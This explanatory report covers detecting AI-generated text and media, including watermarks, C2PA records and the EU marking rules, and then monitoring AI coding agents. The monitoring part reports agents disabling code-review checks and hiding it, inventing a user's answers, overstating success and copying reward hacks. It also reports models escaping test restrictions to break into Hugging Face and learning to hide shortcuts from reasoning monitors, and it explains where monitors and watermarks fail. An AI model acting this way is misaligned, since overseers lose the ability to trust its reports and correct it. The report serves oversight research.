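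If a fire authority used Gemini 3.8 Flash to check 10,000 photographs, 100 of them fake, it would flag 60 fakes and 155 genuine photographs at the error rates in the field test. Among the photographs it passed, the share of fakes would fall from 1% to 0.4%. For small edits like this one, passing the check would provide almost no reassurance. A visit to the shop would show whether the photograph was genuine, but the authority presumably accepts photographs to avoid such visits.

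Election fakes are probably rarer still among the videos a regulator would have to screen. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, withdrawing from the race. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the UK's Electoral Commission is developing a system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. If such a system checked 100,000 clips, ten of them deepfakes, a detector with Gemini's error rates on images would find six and raise about 1,570 false alarms. Asking the candidate is a good second check because candidates know what they said, although some may deny a genuine recording.

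### Whether media detectors decay faster than text detectors

In the published tests, media detectors have lost more accuracy than text detectors, but the comparison is uneven. Nakajima and Mizuno's text classifiers usually still worked on a company's next model, while the accuracy of Shykula and colleagues' video detectors fell to near chance. Those video detectors were trained on 2019 face swaps, so it is fairer to compare them with the text classifier trained on GPT-2, which also failed on modern output. *EA-Swin*, which used recent training data, lost little accuracy on unseen generators. Unlike Nakajima and Mizuno's study, these media studies didn't test detectors from one release to the next, so they don't show how fast accuracy declines. The 2026 field tests also left out specialised commercial products, which did best on the images from 2024.

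Video contains more data than text, and this seems to help detectors. It would explain why they could recognise fakes that people couldn't, and why training on one generator sometimes worked for several others. But this evidence is easier to destroy than evidence in text, because sharing a video usually discards fine detail, while copying an essay preserves every word. A large image also offers little extra evidence when only a small part of it has been edited.

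Updating a video detector is also more expensive. Shykula and colleagues needed about 440 hours of graphics-processor time to make 1,626 clips with open-source generators, or 16 minutes per clip. At that rate, 10,000 training clips would take about 2,700 hours. They bought their clips from commercial generators through a platform whose terms forbid using them to train a detector. Media detectors are therefore likely to lose accuracy faster than text detectors in everyday use, even though an up-to-date media detector may have more evidence to use than any text detector when the file is undamaged.

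## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Detectors of AI-generated text and media usually look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, and those traces can change with every new model. A watermark is a signal that the developer adds on purpose. A detector with the right key can check for that exact signal, which stays the same across models if the developer keeps using it. A signed record of origin is a separate note, attached to a file, that states who or what made the file.

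### A green-list watermark

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and co-authors proposed biasing this draw.

1. The generator combines a secret key with the preceding token to produce numbers that look random but are always the same for the same input.
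2. It uses these numbers to split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The split is different at each step.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the key recreates the lists for a given text and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

A stricter version bans red tokens, but *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that this can harm the text where few words fit. A bonus for green tokens mostly affects choices where several words would fit. Suppose "grey" is green, "overcast" is red, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "grey" by about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. If the only sensible word is red and has a probability of 99.9%, the model will still choose it more than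 99% of the time.

In a text without the watermark, about a share γ of the tokens will be green by chance. If G of the N tokens are green, the test is:

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1−γ)N)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. An unmarked text of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, with γ = 0.5 would have 200 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The table assumes that three in four marked tokens are green.

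| Share of text marked | Green tokens | z | Chance of an unmarked text scoring as high | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 10 | Practically zero | 64 |
| Half | 250 | 5 | About 1 in 3 million | 256 |
| A tenth | 210 | 1 | About 1 in 6 | 6,400 |

With a threshold of 4, the false positive rate is about 1 in 30,000. The detector would catch practically all fully marked texts of this length, about 86% of half-marked ones and about 0.1% of those with a tenth marked. The score rises in proportion to the marked share but only with the square root of the length, so a text with a tenth of the marked share needs 100 times as many tokens to reach the same score. Checking each paragraph separately helps only if the marked passage is long enough. A marked paragraph of 40 tokens would score about 3.2 on its own, which is below the threshold, and each extra paragraph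 checked adds another chance of a false positive.

Watermarks improve on other detectors most by reducing false positives. The lists are random and unrelated to style, so people writing in a second language are no more likely to be flagged than anyone else, and false positives won't rise if people start to write like language models. The detector's owner can calculate the false positive rate in advance and make it very small. In a million texts of which 100 are fully marked, a threshold of 4 would give about 32 false flags and a precision of 76%. A threshold of 5 would probably give no false flags and would still catch the 100 marked texts.

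The z-score is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses an exact test instead. More importantly, its formula treats each token as independent evidence. A phrase that a human author repeats 20 times gets the same colours every time, so the detector should count it only once.

Editing a token also weakens the signal from the next one, because each token determines the next token's lists. If someone replaces every tenth token, about a fifth of the tokens lose their mark and z falls from 10 to 8. If the lists depend on the four preceding tokens instead of just one, half of the tokens lose their mark and z falls to 5.

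### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces the bonus with a tournament. The generator samples several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. Each round pairs the candidates and uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each one a score of 0 or 1. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties settled at random, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the scores for a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

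Suppose the model again gives "grey" and "overcast" 50% each, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability is 75%. With the scores reversed it is 25%, and with equal scores it is 50%. These average to 50%, so the watermark favours neither word overall. But the winning word has a score of 1 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the watermark, and further rounds add evidence. If only one word fits, it wins whatever its score, so it provides no evidence of the watermark.

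Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. The main published result from deployment concerns quality. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that there was no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The experiment did not measure how much Gemini text remains detectable after people edit it.

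### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. By November it had extended the watermark to many older models. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, and that a complete rewrite removes it.

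A detected mark shows that Claude probably processed the text, not that Claude wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude has cleaned it up or translated it. Light proofreading leaves little trace, because most of the words are still the author's. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so if a scientist writes a paper in Chinese and has Claude translate it, the translation will be fully marked. This is another kind of benign trigger, and people who work in a second language will probably encounter it most often.

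The lack of a mark shows even less. Unmarked text might come from another company's model, or from Claude before Anthropic added the watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, even some output from a supported model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may lack a reliable mark if the user changes certain settings.

Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and to businesses that have to check their own output. This makes it harder for evaders to test their texts against the detector before using them, as malware writers do with antivirus products. It also means a student accused of cheating may not be able to check the result.

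Outsiders can't easily confirm that a model's text is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published watermark test on Claude Fable 5.1, using only the model's responses. Anthropic says the model is watermarked, but the test found no watermark in any of ten set-ups. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the sequence of tokens just before it has already occurred. If Claude's version also counts tokens in the user's prompt, any test that asks the model to copy text will measure unmarked text.

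A redesigned test found a strong pattern in Fable's word choices and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. After Anthropic marked those two, one of them showed a similar pattern. These results suggest a watermark, but they were inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable had refused some versions of the test prompt much more often than others. An unmarked model from another company also showed a pattern of about the same size. To check a company's compliance, a regulator would therefore need that company's detector or access to its systems.

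### Limits against a determined opponent

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that an opponent without the key can remove any watermark, including ones nobody has invented yet, if three conditions hold: (1) the opponent can tell whether a changed text is still good enough, (2) the opponent can make small changes that often preserve its quality, and (3) a series of such changes can lead from one good text to almost any other. After enough changes, the result depends so little on the original that the watermark is gone.

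These assumptions are plausible for an ordinary essay, which could be written in a great many ways. They are less plausible for a short factual answer, but such answers have little room for a watermark anyway. Removing a watermark may still take many changes, so the proof is compatible with other proofs that some watermarks survive limited editing. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that detection requires a long enough stretch of text that is still close to what the model wrote.

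Someone can ask a model that doesn't watermark its output to rewrite watermarked text. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, expects this to remove the watermark but possibly make the text worse, since the rewrite has to change many words without any information about which ones carry the watermark. He gives no measurements, but the humanizers that Masrour and colleagues tested tended to make text less fluent. If the model without a watermark writes as well as the one with it, the evader has no reason to use the watermarked model.

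Opponents can also forge marks. In 2024 Jovanović and colleagues reported that, for under $50, they could learn enough about several watermarks to remove them or add them to other text, with an average success rate above 80%. They did not test the versions that Google and Anthropic now use. Forgery is especially dangerous when a detector has almost no accidental false positives, because people will be inclined to treat its result as proof.

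### Signed records of origin

A signed record is a statement of where a file came from, which avoids the need to guess. Camera makers, editing software and AI companies use the main standard, C2PA, which is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

1. A camera or program creates a file and a record of how it did so.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. Almost any change to the contents would produce a different hash.
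3. It signs the record and the hash with a key belonging to the company that made the camera or program, as in code signing.
4. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If both match, the file is unchanged since the company's product signed it.
5. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record becomes a history of the file.

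Signed records can settle some cases that ordinary detectors cannot. If a fire authority accepted only photographs with an unbroken record from the camera, someone who used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a picture would either invalidate the record or leave the edit in its history. But a valid record does not show that a picture is truthful, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen.

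Signed records are easy to lose. Anthropic attaches them to image files that Claude makes, and warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record. The standard therefore does more to support genuine files than to expose fakes, because someone with a genuine photograph has a reason to keep its record, while someone passing off an AI image as a photograph will want to delete the record that identifies it.

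A missing record is more suspicious when more genuine files have one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are fake, and no fake has a camera's record. If 10% of the genuine photographs have one, fakes make up 1.1% of the photographs without a record, barely more than the 1% among all photographs. If 95% of the genuine photographs have one, that share rises to 17%. A missing record would then be a good reason for a second check, though most photographs without one would still be genuine.

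### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the requirement now covers old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

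Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance. The Code generally asks for both a signed record and a watermark on images, audio and video. If a platform strips the record, the watermark may survive. Plain text has nowhere to carry a record, so for text longer than 200 tokens the Code requires only a watermark. With the numbers in the earlier example, a 200-token text would score about 7 if fully marked and about 3.5 if half-marked.

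Companies must offer detectors for their marks, but while detectors for plain text remain less reliable, companies may restrict them to verified experts. The Code makes detection without a mark optional because its drafters did not consider the methods mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the part for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. If each ran its own text watermark with a threshold of 4, about 0.3% of unmarked texts would be flagged by at least one detector. A threshold of 5 would lower this to about 1 in 30,000. Shared systems would still help, because checking a text against so many detectors would be tedious. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID.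 However, as with shared antivirus engines, a method that defeats a shared watermark may work against several companies at once.

Massin also worries that overlapping labels will confuse the public. Officials were still working on common technical standards for marks and detectors when the December deadline arrived, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

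### Models that people can run unmarked

The largest gap is open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers (weights) that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model using software of their choice. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the public version of SynthID-Text, in which the watermark is a processing step in that software, so the person running the model can leave it out. OpenAI has signed the Code, but people can run its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b without a watermark. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three major Chinese developers of open-weight models, were not on the Commission's list in November. The legal duty still applies to them if they provide AI systems in the EU, but it can't make a private user add a watermark.

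Developers can also train a model's weights to produce watermarked text without a separate step. The watermark then survives a change of software, but further training can weaken it. The Code encourages but does not require companies to build watermarks into their models.

A watermark detector's true positive rate depends on which models people choose. Suppose 100 students each submit an AI-written essay, 80 of them use models that watermark their output, and the detector recognises 90% of the watermarked essays. It catches 72 of the 100. If half of the 80 students switch to models without watermarks, it catches 36. Switching may mean using a somewhat weaker model, but it takes much less effort than disguising a text.

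Ordinary detectors would still have to find the rest. In the first case, 28 of the remaining 928 essays are AI-written. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would find about 25 of them and wrongly flag nine human essays, for a precision of about 74%. On the full set, it would have flagged the same nine human essays, but its precision would have been 91%.

Code signing also covers only publishers who take part. But it marks the files that people want to trust, so a computer can refuse unsigned programs, which gives honest publishers a reason to sign. Camera records could work the same way for a newspaper or an insurer that accepts only signed photographs. An AI watermark instead marks the items that someone may want to exclude, so evaders gain by avoiding it. A school can't reject every essay without a watermark, because the essays its students wrote themselves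 don't have one either.

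## Monitoring AI coding agents at work

A company that uses AI agents can record every step they take, whereas a teacher usually sees only the finished essay. The best public evidence on how well such records expose misbehaviour comes from coding agents, which write, test and change software.

### What a monitor reads

In a typical session, someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug or add a feature. The agent writes out its reasoning and makes tool calls, which tell other programs to open a file, run a command or test the code. A log called a transcript records all of this. A monitor is a detector, usually another language model, that reads the transcript and flags actions the agent's operators would object to.

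Some monitors read only an agent's actions, while others also read its reasoning, which can show why it ran a command that looks harmless by itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that access to the reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour that monitors caught from 52% to 80%. The benefit lasts only while agents write down what they are really doing, and training can make them stop.

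Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted. A monitor can also check an action beforehand and block it, but then the agent has to wait for each check, and every false positive interrupts someone's work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a generalised version of the offline pipeline at AI companies:

1. A language model examines the transcripts and flags suspicious ones.
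2. Other programs filter, rank and summarise the flagged transcripts.
3. A small team reads some of the remaining cases, on the order of tens a week, and can escalate them.

People may read very few of the transcripts that monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected figures from Anthropic's own reports. On the company's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most one in a million of all transcripts.

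Suppose 500 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week contain something serious. People can review only 50, so even a perfect filter would show them only 10% of the serious cases. If the filter chose at random, they would see about one serious case every four weeks. Seeing 10% may be enough if the cases share a cause that engineers can fix, but not if each case is different.

Speed matters too, because an agent can keep working while its transcript waits for review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them, though a company would presumably add reviewers.

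### OpenAI's first five months

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending and classified suspicious ones by category and severity.

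Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 100 million, the alert rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which one person could handle if each took an hour to investigate. Even if every alert had been false, the monitor's false positive rate at this threshold would have been no higher than 1 in 10,000, and possibly close to the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson thought intrusion detectors needed.

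The alert rate does not show how much the monitor missed. Suppose there were 30 million sessions, and that 300 of the 1,000 alerts were correct and did not come from tests. Every row of the table is consistent with those numbers.

| Sessions with misbehaviour of at least moderate severity | Base rate | True positive rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2,700 |
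| 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 29,700 |

The absence of top-severity alerts is more informative, but what we can infer from it also depends on the monitor's true positive rate. If the monitor catches half of top-severity cases, there are unlikely to have been more than about six. If it catches 1%, there could have been up to about 300.

OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence that its monitor misses little. First, the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported, and others that nobody had reported. Thirty reports with no misses, for example, would suggest a miss rate of at most about 10% if the reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, but employees probably notice the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Second, the monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. OpenAI acknowledged that the test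 was easier than real use in several respects, and that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real sessions.

The alerts led to improvements. In one case, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before it found an approach that complied. OpenAI discovered that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this. Changing it made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

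A monitor also can't flag a session it never receives. OpenAI reported that its monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Out of 30 million sessions, that could be up to 30,000, or 30 times the number of alerts. Coverage can be nearly complete for one kind of activity and absent for another. In mid-2026, OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning on such tests. OpenAI later extended its monitoring to include them.

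Investigators from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, estimated that even the transcripts of that incident were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, because some of the agents' working environments had been reset or shut down early. Their AI-assisted analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000. No company could review tens of millions of sessions that thoroughly, so developers often run cheap monitors on most activity and use stronger ones only for the riskiest.

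### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's transcripts, but some programmers publish theirs. *SWE-chat* is a growing collection of real sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. The research organisation Transluce examined about 5,000 of these sessions and 3,700 of its own in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026).

Transluce looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. An agent weakens review if it disables, skips or manipulates a check on its own work without the user's permission. It overstates success if it leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript shows. Transluce counted a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use, or if the misconduct was flagrant.

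In one severe case, a code repository required a reviewer's approval for any change to the main version. The agent switched the requirement off, added its own changes, and switched it back on. It told the user only that it was merging the work, and the unreviewed code went into use automatically. In another, a broken tool returned empty answers to 16 questions meant for the user. The agent invented the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

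| Behaviour | Public sessions: all cases | Public sessions: severe | Transluce's sessions: all cases | Transluce's sessions: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The public rates of misbehaviour are high compared with those of other things security teams try to detect. A rate of 1.9% for severe cases is about 1 in 53, while successful attacks made up about 1 in 13,000 alerts at the supercomputing centre. But not all of the agents' misbehaviour was covert. For example, Transluce counted a case in which an agent told the user it had skipped a check. Agents often wrote that skipping a check was pragmatic, especially for a small change, and Transluce attributes many of the severe cases to agents being too eager to finish the job.

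The rates also depend heavily on who supplied the sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's instructions contained detailed rules on code review. Agents given more rules have more to break, so a careful user's agents may appear to behave worse. Nearly four in five public sessions in the review analysis used Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not apply to newer models.

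Some misbehaviour is missing from the count. Transluce found that agents' false statements were easier to catch than their omissions, such as not disclosing that a review never took place, because finding an omission requires checking the whole transcript. Transluce also treated a case as not severe when the transcript did not clearly show how serious it was.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

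People could not read 8,600 transcripts closely, so Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge them against detailed written criteria. For each severe case, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether the verdict should stand. Both models can make mistakes, and even a few false positives can distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour.

With b as the base rate, t as the true positive rate and f as the false positive rate, the share of sessions that the judge flags is:

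flagged rate = t × b + f × (1 − b)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

b = (flagged rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 80%. If it flags 1.9% of sessions, the true rate of severe cases is (1.9% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 1.1%. That is about 57 of the 4,990 public sessions. The judge would correctly flag about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 49 other sessions, so just under half of its flags would be correct.

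The table shows the result for other assumed error rates.

| False positive rate | True rate if the judge catches 80% | True rate if the judge catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

The correction can therefore raise the rate or lower it, even to zero. It matters much less when the thing being detected is common. Barracuda's detectors flagged 51% of spam as AI-written, and correcting for an assumed false positive rate of 2% lowered that share by only about one percentage point.

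Transluce checked its judge against a hand-labelled set of transcripts, but the set was too small to establish such a low error rate. Even zero false flags in 100 innocent transcripts would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3%.

Transluce's own sessions provide a better check. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1% of them for severe weakening of review, there would have been about 37 false cases. The reported rate was 0.0%, which means at most one case after rounding. The judge's false positive rate on those sessions was therefore probably under 0.15%. If it was equally low on the public sessions, most of the 1.9% flagged there were real cases, and any cases the judge missed would make the true rate higher. However, the public sessions had more varied users and rules, which may have led the judge to make more mistakes.

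Either way, the public rate is far above the alert rate at OpenAI. If 1.1% of just ten million OpenAI sessions had involved severe weakening of review, that would be 110,000 cases, compared with about 1,000 alerts of all kinds. The two organisations may define severity differently, OpenAI's agents may behave better under its rules, or its monitor may miss a great deal. Transluce's own low rate makes it plausible that OpenAI's agents behave better, but the published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

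### Misses and false alarms across 22 models

To measure a monitor's misses directly, researchers need examples with known answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, assembled 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response to the same kind of task. The examples cover three types of misbehaviour:

- breaking safety rules or exceeding permissions, for example by writing insecure code
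- letting a hint or a user's opinion distort an answer
- gaming a task, which means appearing to succeed while violating its purpose

The team tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54). A few models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did fairly well on both, so choosing a better model can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other by as much.

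A monitor's instructions also matter. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer violations of safety rules but raised many more false alarms. The requirement helped little with distorted answers, probably because the evidence was spread across the whole response rather than in one passage.

Training a monitor on known misbehaviour did not prepare it for other kinds. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on similar examples fell from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%. However, it then missed 86% of cases in which a model had gamed a coding task. After training on all the available types of misbehaviour, it missed 70% of unfamiliar gaming cases, compared with 49% before any training. The text classifiers that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on one model version were similarly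 weak when applied to a very different version.

Half of the benchmark's examples are deliberately chosen to be misbehaviour, so a monitor's flags are correct much more often on the benchmark than they would be in daily use. If a monitor had no misses and a 3% false positive rate, 97% of its flags on the benchmark would be correct. If 1 in 10,000 real sessions contained misbehaviour, only about one flag in 300 would be. On 30 million sessions, the monitor would raise about 900,000 false alarms, whereas OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts in total.

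The benchmark probably understates what the best monitors can do. Yang, Hu and colleagues mainly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and stronger models have appeared since. But most of the examples are much shorter than the transcript of a long coding session, where a monitor may have to find one bad action among hundreds of ordinary ones.

### What companies publish

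AI companies run tests of this kind on their own monitors using synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what they publish about the results and concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective monitoring is overall at Anthropic or OpenAI. These are the only two companies GovAI knows to have published anything on the subject.

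Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's reported true positive rates are above 80%. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 synthetic attacks and the filters keep 60% of those, 48 reach a person. If reviewers recognise 90% of the 48, they escalate about 43. The 60% and 90% are invented, but they show how a company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 80% of attacks when the whole system catches only 43%. OpenAI's comparison with employee reports has the weakness described above.

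GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of agents' output that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones. This may be the hardest part, since nobody has a large collection of real attacks by misaligned agents to copy. Antivirus research shows how much unrealistic tests can overstate detection. In Kaya and colleagues' study, a detector that caught 95% of malware in a standard sandbox test caught 17% on users' machines.

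Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole pipeline by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They cite American airport security, which adds fake images of weapons to live X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. If a company planted 300 flaws and its pipeline caught them all, the miss rate for flaws of that kind would probably be below 1%. The test might underestimate the miss rate, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers, and Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human-review stages.

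### When misbehaviour spreads

The calculations so far treat the base rate as fixed, but it can change quickly when agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents were told not to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

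When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

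The table applies these two base rates to a monitor assumed to catch 80% of cheats and wrongly flag 1% of honest work.

| For every 1,000 agents | 2% cheat | 44% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught | 16 | 352 |
| Cheats missed | 4 | 88 |
| Honest agents flagged | 10 | 6 |
| Precision | 62% | 98% |

Precision is higher in the second column because cheating is no longer rare. But the number of flags rises from 26 to 358, and misses increase 22-fold even though the monitor's true positive rate hasn't changed. A company with just enough reviewers for 26 flags would be overwhelmed by 358. A sudden rise in flags is useful evidence that something has changed, even if nobody has time to read them all.

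These results come from an artificial task, and the cheating was not well hidden. After Vaid revised the program that searched for cheats, 99.4 to 100% of its flags were correct in the next six experiments. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, and the behaviour varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model was. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem, so the cheating did not always carry over to new work.

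Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat there also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After three rounds, the rate of cheating in the networks was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

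## AI systems that can adapt to being watched

Malware authors find out which of their programs antivirus products catch, then change the next ones to avoid detection. Nobody writes and revises an AI agent's misbehaviour like this, so if agents become better at evading monitors, the improvement must have another source. It could be training that rewards behaviour nobody flagged, a developer's choice among several versions of a model, or the agent's own reasoning about whether anyone is watching.

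### Training against a monitor

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Of these, 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. A monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and the developer gives no reward for those it catches. In this simplified example, each uncaught shortcut leads to one of the same kind in the next round, and each caught one leads to none.

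| Round | Shortcuts | Subtle share | Caught | Missed | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10% | 820 | 180 | 82% |
| Second | 180 | 50% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Third | 90 | 90% | 16 | 74 | 18% |

The training cuts the number of shortcuts by 91% and the number the monitor misses by more than half. But the monitor now catches only 18% of the remaining shortcuts, although nobody altered it or intended to evade it. Flags fell by 98%, so a developer who counted only flags would think the problem had almost gone.

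The result is worse if a shortcut earns more reward than honest work. If each uncaught shortcut leads to 1.2 shortcuts in the next round, the subtle ones grow by 8% a round (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08) while the obvious ones die out. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and developers rarely know these rates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure them, using a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

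Choosing among models can have a similar effect without any training against the monitor. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model, ten of which misbehave, and the tests catch eight of those ten. If the developer discards the eight, two of the remaining 92 misbehave. If it instead reworks the eight until they pass, and four of them still misbehave in situations the tests don't cover, six of the 100 passing versions misbehave.

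### Penalties on written reasoning

Monitors catch more when they can read an agent's reasoning, so a developer might penalise a model for writing about shortcuts. OpenAI tried this in a 2025 experiment on o3-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. According to *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay critical of the company, the model earned rewards for taking shortcuts and penalties for reasoning about them explicitly. It learned to take shortcuts that monitors of its reasoning missed.

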